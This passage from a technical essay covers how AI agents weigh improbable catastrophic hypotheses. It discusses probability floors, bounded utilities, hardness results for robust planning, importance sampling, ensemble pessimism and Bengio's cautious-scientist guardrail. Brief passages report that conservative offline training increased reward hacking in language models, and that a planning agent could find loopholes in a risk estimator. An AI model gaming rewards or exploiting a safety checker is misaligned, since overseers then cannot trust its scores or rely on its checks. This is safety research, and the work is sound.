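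Which hypotheses the cut-off excludes also depends on how the designer divides the possibilities. For example, splitting H5 into ten versions pushes them all below a floor. Dividing time into steps causes the same problem. A risk of one in 100,000 per day is below Buffon's threshold every day, but over 30 years it adds up to about a 10% chance of disaster.

An agent can largely avoid this by adding up the weights of the hypotheses under which a plan does very badly over its whole duration, and comparing the total with the threshold. Splitting a hypothesis doesn't change the total. In the earlier example with ten million low-weight hypotheses that are disastrous for plan B, the total would be 10%, far above any reasonable threshold. However, the agent has to evaluate each plan under the hypotheses that the cut-off was meant to let it ignore, and someone still has to define "very badly".

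### Limiting how much an outcome can count

Another remedy is to limit the utilities, the values the agent assigns to outcomes, instead of the probabilities. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with weight w can change the difference between two plans' averages by at most w. A mugger whose story has a weight of one in a trillion can then affect the choice only if the plans were already within a trillionth of each other, however large a number he names.

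Someone has to set the limit, and where they set it can decide the choice, just as H5's weight did. In the running example, plan B has the higher average as long as its loss under H5 is below 9,685. If the real loss is five billion, an agent that caps losses at 9,000 chooses plan B, and one that caps them at 10,000 chooses plan A. Both agents also treat a loss of 10,000 and a loss of five billion as equal. Once an agent expects to reach its limit whatever it does, it has no reason to avoid making things worse.

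Limiting only the gains protects a planner from the mugger's promises but not from his threats. Liaw and Plaut use a limit like this because they consider a single catastrophic action more plausible than a single action with an arbitrarily large benefit.

A minimum rule can still paralyze an agent when values are bounded, and the bounds make ties more likely. Rewards in Cohen and Hutter's design lie between 0 and 1, so every plan that is disastrous under some kept hypothesis can score exactly zero. Without the lower limit, the agent could at least choose the plan whose worst case is least bad.

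## Why the full set of hypotheses cannot be computed

The running example has five hypotheses and two plans, so anyone can check its scores by hand. An agent with a much longer list has to find the hypotheses that matter, compute how well each one predicted the data, draw enough samples if it can't consider every hypothesis, and search for a plan that allows for what it will learn along the way. Any one of these tasks can take too much computation even when the others take little.

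### Finding the hypotheses that matter

With a floor of 0.0001, the agent keeps at most 10,000 hypotheses. A computer can easily handle that many, but the agent still has to find out which ones to keep.

Under a complexity prior, which halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit of program, the search is short before any data arrive. Only programs of 13 bits or fewer start with a weight of at least 0.0001. Data make the search longer, because a long program that predicted the data well can overtake a short one that predicted them badly. Suppose the best hypothesis found so far started at 0.9 and gave each of n observations a probability of 0.9. The product of its prior weight and its likelihood is then 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. A rival's product can't exceed its prior weight, so the rival can have a posterior weight of 0.0001 only if

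rival's prior weight ≥ 0.0001 × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹

After 20 observations, the agent has to consider programs of up to 16 bits. Each further observation adds about 0.15 bits, so after about 570 observations the limit is 100 bits.

There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of 100 bits. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Nearly all of these strings are useless as world models, but the agent still has to rule them out. Cohen and Hutter's procedure for the coverage rule is certain to stop, but it may also have to check an astronomical number of hypotheses first.

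If the list includes every program, no computer can calculate the exact posterior, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will finish. A program that has run for a year without producing a prediction may produce one tomorrow or never. If it does, its weight adds to the total, and the agent must divide every program's weight by that total. The agent can add up the weights of the programs that have finished so far, but it can't tell how much weight is still missing. An unfinished program of 10 bits has a prior weight of about 0.001, as much as H5.

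A time limit on each program makes the posterior computable, and the list in the precedent theorem has such a limit. But the limit doesn't shorten the search for 100-bit programs.

### Computing a single weight

Even a short list of hypotheses can be hard to compute with, because Bayes' rule uses the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data. Suppose H5 describes a machine with 50 hidden parts, each either worn or sound, and the gauge reading depends on which are worn. The obvious way to calculate the probability of a red reading is to add up the results for all 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵ of them. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more parts in the same time.

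Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculations of this kind are NP-hard in general. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

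Cooper's proof starts from a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions they must meet. It replaces each variable with a fair coin toss and adds an alarm that sounds if and only if the tosses meet every condition. The probability that the alarm sounds is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always compute that probability quickly could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem.

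An approximate answer would often be good enough. The agent can estimate how often the alarm sounds to within a percentage point by simulating the coin tosses many times. This stops working when the agent has to condition on a rare observation, because almost no simulation matches it. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these conditional probabilities is also NP-hard, even if the answer may be wrong by any fixed margin below one half, the margin that always guessing 50% already guarantees.

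These worst-case theorems imply that no fast method works for every model, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. The models a particular agent uses may still be easy to handle. If each part's condition depends only on the part before it, a computer can process the parts one at a time, in a few hundred steps instead of 10¹⁵. The imitator in the travel-agent test updated 531,441 models exactly, because each model gave its predictions directly.

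The hard cases can still matter in practice. An alarm that sounds for only one combination of 50 conditions is a reasonable model of an accident that happens only when many things go wrong together. A cautious planner needs to know about such accidents, and a method that is fast on ordinary cases may miss them.

### Drawing hypotheses at random

An agent that can't consult every hypothesis may draw some at random, each with a probability equal to its weight. The chance that n independent draws include a hypothesis of weight w at least once is

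1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

| Weight | Chance that ten draws include it | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (H4) | 3.9% | about 750 |
| 0.001 (H5) | 1.0% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | about 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | about 3 million |

The number of draws needed for a 95% chance of finding a particular hypothesis is about 3 divided by its weight. If 10,000 hypotheses each have a weight of 0.0001, 30,000 draws would leave about 500 of them unfound, and a 95% chance of finding them all takes about 122,000 draws.

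Seeing a hypothesis once doesn't reveal its weight either. Suppose the agent draws 1,000 hypotheses and ranks the plans by their average value over the sample. There is a 37% chance that H5 never appears, and plan B then seems to be worth about 19.6. If H5 appears exactly once, plan B's sample average is about 14.6, close to its true average. If H5 appears twice or more, plan B's sample average drops to about 9.6 or less, and the agent prefers plan A. The agent therefore picks plan A about 26% of the time and plan B about 74% of the time, although the weights and values never change.

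The tail average tolerates a badly wrong weight for H5, but it can't reflect a hypothesis that isn't in the sample. Without H5, plan B's tail average typically rises from −492 to about 9.2, above plan A's of about 8.6, so the agent would pick plan B.

Sampling also doesn't avoid the computation that inference requires. These figures assume that the agent can already draw hypotheses according to their posterior weights, which is in general about as hard as computing the weights.

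### Planning for what the agent will learn

Even if the agent has a short list of hypotheses with exact weights, it still has to find a good plan, and the best plan may depend on everything it observes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two hypotheses. From a starting room, the agent chooses one of two actions. One leads to a good room with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad room with no reward, and the agent then returns to the start. The hypotheses differ on which action leads to the good room.

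An agent that uses the same odds on every visit can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin each time. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first agent is guaranteed a total discounted reward of about 2.37 and the second about 4.29. Grand-Clément credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with proving that an agent may need this kind of memory to get the best worst-case result.

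The number of plans with memory grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose at each step the agent picks one of two actions and then sees red or green. A complete plan specifies an action for the start, one for each colour the agent might see first, one for each sequence of two colours, and so on.

| Steps | Actions the plan has to name | Number of possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
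| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

An agent that maximises the average can avoid comparing all of these by drawing a tree of possible futures and working out the weights it would have at each branch. It chooses the best last action for each set of weights, then works backwards one step at a time. After ten steps, the tree has about a million branches with two actions and two colours, and 10²⁰ with ten actions and ten possible observations.

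The tree has to branch over future weights because the right action in the same situation can depend on them. Plan B may be worth trying after four green readings of the gauge but not after a red one, so the agent can't assign a single value to "standing in front of the gauge". *Solving Multi-Model MDPs* makes this point about multi-model decision processes, in which one plan has to do well on average over a weighted list of models. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) looks only for plans that depend on the current state and time step.

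Branches sometimes merge, which makes the tree much smaller. For example, the order of independent gauge readings doesn't matter, so ten readings lead to only 11 possible sets of weights instead of 1,024. Branches rarely merge this much when the observations are richer.

Plans without memory are easier to store, but not necessarily easier to find. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that finding the single memoryless plan with the best average over a set of known models is NP-hard even with three steps, and so is finding one guaranteed to earn slightly more than seven eighths of the best possible average. With so few steps, an agent with memory could work backwards through the tree, but an agent without memory has to find one action for each state that suits many models at once, and there are too many combinations to try.

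### Worst-case planning when the uncertainties are independent

Working backwards is harder for an agent that maximises a minimum. The worst hypothesis depends on the whole plan, so the agent can't choose its last action first. The difficulty disappears if what is possible in one state doesn't depend on what is true in any other state. Researchers call such a set of possibilities rectangular.

The agent can then find the worst case separately for each state. The value v(s) of a state s is

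v(s) = the highest, over the agent's odds of actions, of the lowest expected (reward + γ × v(next state))

where the lowest is over the possibilities at s alone. The agent starts with any guess for the values and recalculates all of them repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error at least by the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes at most 44 rounds to reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size.

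Suppose there are 100 states, and each could behave in one of two extreme ways. Combining these possibilities gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, complete world models. The agent considers only two possibilities at each of the 100 states, so it never has to list the complete models. Planning with all of them can therefore be easier than planning with two arbitrary models.

*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says the best worst-case plan can be found in polynomial time when the set of possibilities is rectangular and convex. A set is convex if any mixture of two possibilities in it is also in it. In the two-room example, making the set convex adds a world where each action leads to the good room half the time. Nothing the agent learns can help it in that world, so the best worst-case plan no longer benefits from learning, and its guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37.

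Assuming independence can also make the agent guard against combinations it knows are impossible. Suppose a traveller has to cross two bridges and knows that exactly one of them is unsafe. An agent that treats the bridges independently will plan for the case where both are unsafe.

### When one hypothesis links every state

A hypothesis such as H5 is a complete world model that describes how every state behaves. If it is right about one state, it is right about all of them, so the agent can't choose the worst case for each state separately. Li (2025) proves in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that planning with just two such hypotheses is NP-hard for agents that don't use memory.

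The proof uses an agent that passes a row of checkpoints and goes left or right at each. Under one hypothesis, each checkpoint has a penalty for going left and none for going right; under the other, the same penalty applies to going right instead. If the penalties are 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, an agent that goes left at the first two checkpoints and right at the others gets a total penalty of 15 under either hypothesis. No fixed list of lefts and rights has a better worst case, because the totals under the two hypotheses always add up to 30. Finding the best list in general means determining whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard.

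This proof has limited implications for agents that learn. An agent with memory learns which hypothesis is true at the first checkpoint and loses nothing after that, so its worst-case loss is 8 instead of 15. Also, splitting numbers is hard only when they have many digits, because with fewer digits a computer can tabulate every possible sum. Li excludes memory because the space needed to store a plan that uses it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. He also proves NP-hardness for plans that randomise, and gives a three-step example in which one plan is better than every slightly different plan but is not the best overall, so methods that improve a plan in small steps can get stuck on it.

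Memory doesn't remove the problem in general. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), the agent knows that only a limited number of states behave unusually, but not which ones. Deciding whether some plan guarantees a given reward is NP-hard even if the plan can use memory and each state's behaviour is a mixture of two known possibilities.

If the agent describes its hypotheses by constraints instead of listing them, even scoring one fixed plan can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément explains a proof in which a traveller moves between cities and earns a reward whenever they are at home. The traveller makes no decisions, and an adversary chooses the probability of each move along the existing roads. For each city, the probabilities of moving into it from all the cities must add up to one. The worst case for the traveller is a tour that visits every other city exactly once before returning home,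 if the roads allow one. Computing the worst case therefore determines whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. With a short explicit list, the agent can avoid this difficulty by scoring the plan under each hypothesis and taking the lowest result.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes another proof in which the agent also has only one action. That proof uses many constraints that link the states, whereas the paper studies sets with only one such constraint. The hardness result for general sets therefore doesn't show whether the problem is hard for the sets the paper studies.

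Some linked hypotheses still allow the agent to work backwards, but Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, finds that they don't lead to a different assessment of how good a plan is. An agent that wants its score to reflect the links between states therefore has to give up working backwards.

### Where learning becomes hard

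Infra-Bayesian hypotheses don't have to describe the world exactly, but they can still be hard to compute with. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for one case of the robust bandit problem, and they also show that a small change can make the problem intractable.

In the tractable case, the arms are the points of one ball and the outcomes are the points of another. The reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the chosen arm to the average outcome, and the adversary may do anything that satisfies them. The solutions of these equations must also cut through the ball of outcomes at an angle instead of only grazing its edge.

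The learner maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, as its current guess about which combinations of arm and average outcome are possible. It picks the arm with the best worst-case score, which gives less weight to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It plays that arm until the average outcome is clearly inconsistent with the guess, then enlarges the ellipsoid to fit that average. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T.

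The learner has regret of order √T. A simpler version, which always plays each arm for a block of fixed length, has regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret after a million rounds is 1,000 for the learner and 10,000 for the simpler version. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, a language model they gave their notes to. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit is already known.

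The calculation is fast because the inner step, minimising over outcomes, is a convex problem. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite this minimum as a maximum, so choosing an arm becomes a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints. The number of constraints doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, and a known algorithm solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

They prove that each of the following changes makes the problem NP-hard:

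| Change to the tractable case | What a fast learner could then solve |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex: lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one | Dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them |
| Arms form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, such as a cube | The same problem |
| The equations' coefficients for the outcome depend on the arm | Finding out whether a network contains a group of k points that are all linked to one another |

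The first change is ordinary, since the probabilities of several possible events form such a list. The second shows why corners matter, because a cube in n dimensions has only 2n sides but 2ⁿ corners, and each corner can represent a way of dividing n points into two groups. Kosoy and Pathak choose the hypothesis so that an arm's guaranteed reward rises with the number of links between the groups. The problem can be easy when the polytope has few corners. For example, if the arms form a simplex, the learner can treat each corner as a separate arm and use a standard bandit algorithm.

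In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Learning must then be hard too, because a fast learner with low regret could be turned into a planner by running it against a simulated adversary that follows the known hypothesis, then randomly choosing one of the arms the learner played.

Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where planning is easy but learning is still hard. The true hypothesis is a secret group of k points, and the best arm is that same group, so anyone who knows the hypothesis knows what to play. In every round, the adversary shows the learner the same network, in which every pair in the secret group is linked. The reward for naming a group is the share of its pairs that are linked. A learner with low regret would soon have to name a fully linked group, and finding one is NP-hard. More data wouldn't help, because the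 learner has seen the whole network after the first round.

Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in their reinforcement-learning setting, where actions change the agent's situation. They cite one that does so for two-player games, but it requires the opponent's actions to be observable, which they consider unnatural for the problems they have in mind.

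## Approximations that keep the dangerous hypotheses, and how to test them

An agent that can consult only a few hundred hypotheses should pick ones that could change its choice. If it samples them by weight alone, it will usually miss H5. It can instead sample by stakes as well as weight, train a few models and penalise plans on which they disagree, or search directly for a bad but plausible model. It can also cover many possibilities with one adjustable hypothesis. Any of these methods can still miss the danger, so the designer has to test the method on deliberately planted hazards.

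### Sampling by weight times stakes

Suppose the agent estimates plan B's average by drawing hypotheses in proportion to their weights and averaging the plan's values under them. A single draw has a standard deviation of about 159, nearly all of it due to H5. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimate, is this figure divided by the square root of the number of draws, so the agent needs about 25,000 draws to bring it down to 1.

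Importance sampling reduces this number. The agent draws dangerous hypotheses more often than their weights justify, and corrects for it by multiplying each value by

true weight ÷ probability of drawing that hypothesis

If it draws H5 half the time, each draw of H5 counts as −5,000 × 0.002 = −10, and each draw of H1 counts as 20 × 1.998, or about 40. The estimate is still right on average, but single draws now vary far less. The saving depends on how the agent chooses the sampling probabilities:

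| How the agent samples plan B | Draws needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|
| By weight alone | about 25,000 |
| H5 half the time | about 610 |
| By weight times the size of the value (H5 20% of the time) | about 390 |
| H5 half the time, dividing by the sum of the correction factors | about 110 |
| H5 99.9% of the time | about 386,000 |
| H5 evaluated once, the others sampled by weight | 3 |

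Dividing by the sum of the correction factors instead of by the number of draws makes the estimate slightly biased, but the bias is well worth accepting here. Drawing H5 nearly every time is worse than plain sampling, because the correction multiplies the rare draws of H1 by 999. If H5 is already on an explicit list, the agent should evaluate it once instead of sampling it. Importance sampling is for cases with too many dangerous possibilities to list, such as all the ways a pedestrian might step into the road.

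Thrun, Langford and Verma (2001), in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, applied the idea to robots that track their own condition. A particle filter keeps a fixed number of guesses, called particles, about something hidden, such as where the robot is or whether a wheel has jammed. A particle can equally well stand for a world model. At each step, the ordinary filter does three things:

1. It moves every particle forward according to what the robot's action should do.
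2. It weights each particle by the probability that the particle gave to the new sensor reading.
3. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to those weights.

In a standard particle filter, improbable states soon lose all their particles. The risk-sensitive filter draws its initial particles in proportion to prior probability times risk. At each time step, it then multiplies each particle's weight by the risk of its new state divided by the risk of its old one. The earlier risk terms cancel, so the particles end up distributed in proportion to posterior probability times the risk of the current state.

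The risk of a state is the extra cost the robot should expect if it has lost track of its state. Thrun and colleagues calculate it by comparing a robot that knows its state and acts well with one that doesn't know its state and acts partly at random and partly as badly as possible. In the running example, we can take the risk to be the loss from following the wrong plan, which is 5,008 under H5 and 10 under H1. H5 then gets about 34% of the particles, and a set of ten particles includes H5 98% of the time, compared with 1% in an ordinary filter. The agent has to divide the risk back out before it computes an average, or it will treat H5 as 34% likely to be true.

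One test used data from Pearl, a robot assistant in a home for elderly people, which was not allowed to cross certain boundaries in a crowded dining room. After Pearl completely lost track of its position, the risk-sensitive filter needed 89 steps to find it again at one dangerous location, compared with 120 for the ordinary filter. At two other locations it needed 203 steps instead of 301 and 53 instead of 63. Boundary violations fell from 96 to 57 on average over 20 repetitions, with almost no extra computation. In a second test, on faults in a rover's wheels, the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive one made practically none with 1,000. That result is weaker evidence, because the data were simulated and the researchers tuned the cost function by hand.

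Planners that sample possible futures have the same difficulty with rare catastrophes, as Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017) point out in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) modifies a planner called DESPOT to address this difficulty. At every step, DESPOT samples up to a few hundred scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines the outcome of every later chance event. It looks for the plan with the best average outcome over these scenarios, takes that plan's first action, observes the result and starts again. The modified version samples its scenarios from a different distribution and weights them to correct for the change.

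To find that distribution, Luo and colleagues ran the ordinary planner 50,000 times in simulation and recorded the total reward that followed each kind of state. The new planner draws a state in proportion to

natural probability × √(mean² + variance of that reward)

so it favours states where results are extreme or erratic.

In their simplest test, a tiger is behind the right-hand of two doors with probability 1% and otherwise behind the left. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 10, but opening the right-hand door when the tiger is there gives a penalty of 10,000. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. The learned distribution puts the tiger behind the right-hand door in 60% of scenarios. With 32 scenarios the new planner was close to optimal, while DESPOT didn't reach that level even with 500.

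The average total reward in this test rose from −2.20 to 3.75. In a mine-clearing task it rose from −11.09 to −3.69, because the robot set off fewer mines. A rock-collecting task without rare disasters showed no clear gain, with 18.68 against 18.37.

Luo and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the largest possible correction factor, and these factors multiply over time. If the sampler draws some ordinary event half as often as it should at each of ten steps, the largest combined factor is 1,024. A sampling distribution that concentrates on disasters can therefore produce poor estimates of everything else.

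Both methods also need some idea of the danger before they can look for it. Luo and colleagues described states by a few features they chose themselves, such as the distance to the nearest mine, and relied on the ordinary planner to run into trouble during its 50,000 practice runs. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per run has only about a 5% chance of appearing in those runs.

### A few learned models and a penalty for disagreement

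An agent that learns its world model from data usually has no list of hypotheses with exact weights. A common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of neural networks trained on the same data, which the agent treats as equally likely hypotheses. Much of the work on ensembles is in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything itself. An agent that can explore may do well to overrate unfamiliar actions, since trying them is informative. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an offline agent with the same habit will confidently choose actions that its data barely cover. It therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the general form is

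penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty is usually measured by how much the networks disagree, for example by the standard deviation of their predictions, and λ sets the degree of caution. The usual references are two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL. MOPO lowers the reward more as the uncertainty grows, while MOReL builds a pessimistic model that discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar states.

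Suppose five networks predict 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 for plan B and all predict 10 for plan A. The standard deviation for plan B is only about 0.63 because none of the five networks resembles H5. With λ = 1, plan B therefore scores 19.4 and plan A scores 10. The agent would prefer plan A only if λ were about 16 or more, and at that setting it would also reject many harmless plans.

This is likely even with good training. If each network were a random draw from the exact posterior, five of them would include H5 only 0.5% of the time. Real training is less favourable, because it pushes every network towards the best fit. The networks typically share an architecture, a learning rule and a dataset, so they may all extrapolate in the same way beyond the data. Their disagreement shows how much a prediction varies with the random details of training, and this variation can be much smaller than the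 prediction's error.

Disagreement can still be a useful sign that an action is unfamiliar. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble on records of a two-armed gambling machine in which nobody had pulled the second arm. The networks' estimated uncertainty was about ten times larger for that arm than for the other. But if the training data include no loss of 5,000, nothing in particular would lead a network to predict one, however unfamiliar the arm is.

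Making the networks more different can make the agent perform worse. In his bachelor's thesis, *Acting in the Face of Uncertainty*, Van Wolfswinkel (2024) used five networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. Splitting the data among them would have made them more diverse, but the agent performed worse that way. Even without the split, the ensemble penalty gave the best results of the three kinds of penalty he tried on a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

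Training each network on a random resample of the records also creates diversity, as *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) does with three models that predict reward. A resample leaves out any given record about 37% of the time. If only one record shows a hazard, there is about a 70% chance that some of the three models are trained on it and some aren't, which should make their predictions disagree. Resampling can't help if no record shows the hazard.

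Enlarging an ensemble can make the agent more cautious without changing any other setting. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, draw N models from a larger pool and, for each action, rank them by the value they predict will follow. They keep the k lowest values, which tend to be lower when N is larger, and average them with weights proportional to exp(−value/t). If the three kept models predict 8, 9 and 10, the score is about 8.4 for t = 1 and 8.9 for t = 10. The score approaches the minimum as t shrinks and the ordinary average of the kept models as t grows.

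Lin and colleagues prove that the expected score never rises as N grows with k fixed, and never falls as k grows with N fixed. The worst 2 of 100 models are on average worse than the worst 2 of 10, so a designer who enlarges the ensemble also has to reconsider k. The score lets the agent be cautious without rejecting a plan because of a single model. Lin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks with fixed settings.

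The score is a lower bound on the plan's true value if the ensemble almost certainly contains the true model. Lin and colleagues consider this condition easy to meet with enough data and a large pool. That is plausible for actions the data cover well, but hardly plausible for plan B, which nobody has tried.

Ni and colleagues argue against building in any pessimism. In their gambling machine, the familiar arm pays 1 with 50% probability, and an episode lasts 100 rounds. With a large enough pessimism penalty, the agent always pulls that arm. An agent that maximises its average over the ensemble tries the other arm first, then sticks with whichever is better. Spending ten rounds on an arm that pays 10% of the time lowers its average for the episode from 0.5 to 0.46, while finding an arm that pays 90% of the time raises it to 0.9.

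NEUBAY is a full method built on this principle. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well overall as the leading pessimistic methods, and it beat the best previous results on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or was mediocre but covered a moderate range of actions. This makes sense, since imitating poor behaviour is seldom worthwhile.

NEUBAY controls overestimation by simulating long futures, often of 64 to 512 steps. It estimates an action's value by adding the simulated rewards over H steps to γᴴ times a learned estimate of the value of everything after step H, which is the part most prone to overestimation. With γ = 0.99, the learned estimate is weighted at 95% after 5 steps but at less than 1% after 500. The method still uses disagreement between the networks, but to stop a simulated future once it becomes unreliable rather than to penalise it.

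These results are good evidence that pessimism can waste reward, but they don't settle whether to try plan B, because the gambling machine has no traps. Averaging over an ensemble protects the agent only if some member predicts the trap.

*Pessimism's Paradox* examines agents that train offline and then continue learning online. In its experiments with language models, more conservative offline training increased reward hacking, contrary to designers' usual assumption that it makes the later stage safer. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The failure arises on inputs unlike the training data.

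*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats predicted reward and uncertainty as two separate objectives and produces a range of plans, from cautious to bold, so no single penalty has to be chosen in advance. This makes the trade-off visible, but according to the paper, both quantities may be wrong where data are thin. The method measures uncertainty as the largest standard deviation that any network predicts for its own output. If all five networks were confident and wrong in the same way, plan B could look both profitable and safe.

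### Searching for the worst plausible model

An agent can also search for a model like H5 instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. Adversarial model training alternates between improving the plan against the current world model and changing the model so that the plan does as badly as possible while the model still fits the data. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes built an offline reinforcement learner of this kind, RAMBO, in 2022.

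The result depends on what counts as fitting the data. Records of plan A that fit H5 fit a world in which plan B loses five billion equally well. If the search uses only fit, it can pick that world, and any untried plan will look catastrophic. The search therefore has to use prior weights too. Training also changes the model in small steps, so it may stop at a mildly unfavourable model when reaching a much worse one would have required a bigger change.

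In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes training a neural network to produce the worrying hypotheses directly. Given the data and a proposed action, the network generates hypotheses that would be probable if the action were known to cause harm. This is a form of amortised inference, in which most of the computation happens once, during training, so each later query takes little time.

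Suppose again that plan B is certain to cause harm under H5 and has a 0.1% chance of doing so otherwise. Given that harm occurs, H5's probability rises from 0.1% to about 50%. An ideal sampler of this kind would therefore produce H5 in about half of its draws, without a designer marking it as important.

The system then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and rejects the action if any product exceeds a threshold. Like a floor on weights, this can miss a danger spread over many hypotheses. Bengio also suggests using random samples to put a confidence interval around the probability of harm. He thinks it would be even better to have a network construct a mathematical proof that no hypothesis exceeds the threshold.

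To find the worst hypothesis quickly, Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low temperature, which means raising all the products to a high power before drawing. H5's product for plan B is 0.001 and H1's is 0.0009, so ordinary sampling draws them almost equally often. If the products are raised to the tenth power, H5 is drawn about 74% of the time. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the kept set under the relative-weight rule is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

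Errors in the estimated weights are especially harmful here because the search favours hypotheses whose weights are too high. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to hypotheses instead of plans. Suppose a million disaster stories should each have a weight of one in a billion, and the network's estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The most overestimated story will typically get a weight of about 0.00007. With a cut-off of 0.00001, the search would find that story and veto a plan for no good reason.

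An agent searching for plans exploits errors in the opposite direction. If the risk estimate wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans and the agent proposes 1,000 different ones, at least one is almost certain to pass. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Bengio considers missing a right hypothesis, rather than including a wrong one, the really serious danger, because it can make the system confidently wrong about harm. If the network gives weight to a wrong hypothesis, it will occasionally produce that hypothesis, so the system can check it against the data and correct the network. Until then, the agent is only more cautious than necessary. But if the network gives a good hypothesis almost no weight, it will almost never produce that hypothesis, and sampling won't reveal the omission.

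His remedies are to sample from a second, more exploratory generator and to make sure the system considers every theory people have written down. The system would then at least miss only dangers that people have missed too. He also wants the same network to supply the hypotheses used to choose actions and to reject them. An agent that had never thought of H5 then couldn't exploit it deliberately, although it could still do so by accident.

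The exploding-bandit experiment didn't test any of this, since its guardrails could check all 1,024 hidden strings directly. Bengio and colleagues see earlier work on amortised inference, with cause-and-effect graphs and language models, as a sign that the search is feasible. In 2026, Lin and colleagues presented a working ensemble method that is related but much more limited. It finds the worst models for each action, but only among those it has already trained.

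### Fewer hypotheses, or more reasoners

One hypothesis with an adjustable number can replace thousands of fixed ones. In the earlier daily plan, the true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, but it is 1 in a million under the model that fits best. Suppose the agent instead estimates this chance from data, starting from a standard prior equivalent to having seen one disaster in 1,000 days. After 1,000 days without a disaster, its estimate is 1 in 2,000. If a disaster happens the next day, the estimate rises to 2 in 2,001, almost exactly the true chance. The agent only has to store two counts.

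The agent has to keep the range of possibilities when it scores a plan. If it merges H4 and H5 into one hypothesis with a weight of 0.005 and averages over the uncertain loss first, plan B is worth −996 under the merged hypothesis. Plan B's overall average is still correct, but its average over the worst 0.1% of outcomes rises from −5,000 to −996.

An adjustable number also covers only the kind of variation the designer thought of. In the model with an adjustable chance of disaster, that chance is still the same every day, so the model can't represent a machine that is safe for 1,000 days and then wears out. Bengio and colleagues suggest a more flexible shortcut, in which hypotheses are partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. They leave open how to derive bounds from these explanations.

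Several reasoners can also divide a long list of hypotheses among themselves. Human experts do this when they take different theories seriously and compare them through experiments and argument. Ten programs with 10,000 hypotheses each could cover 100,000 if their lists didn't overlap. To combine the lists, each program has to report prior weight times likelihood for every hypothesis, because weights that add up to one within each program aren't comparable across programs. A hypothesis with 90% of the weight on a poor list may have only a millionth of the weight on the combined list.

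The benefit depends on how independent the reasoners are. If each of ten reasoners independently has a 90% chance of overlooking H5, the chance that all of them overlook it is about 35%. If they all learned from the same data in the same way, that chance could still be close to 90%. The reasoners should use the data to check every hypothesis that any of them proposes, rather than vote.

### Testing an approximation

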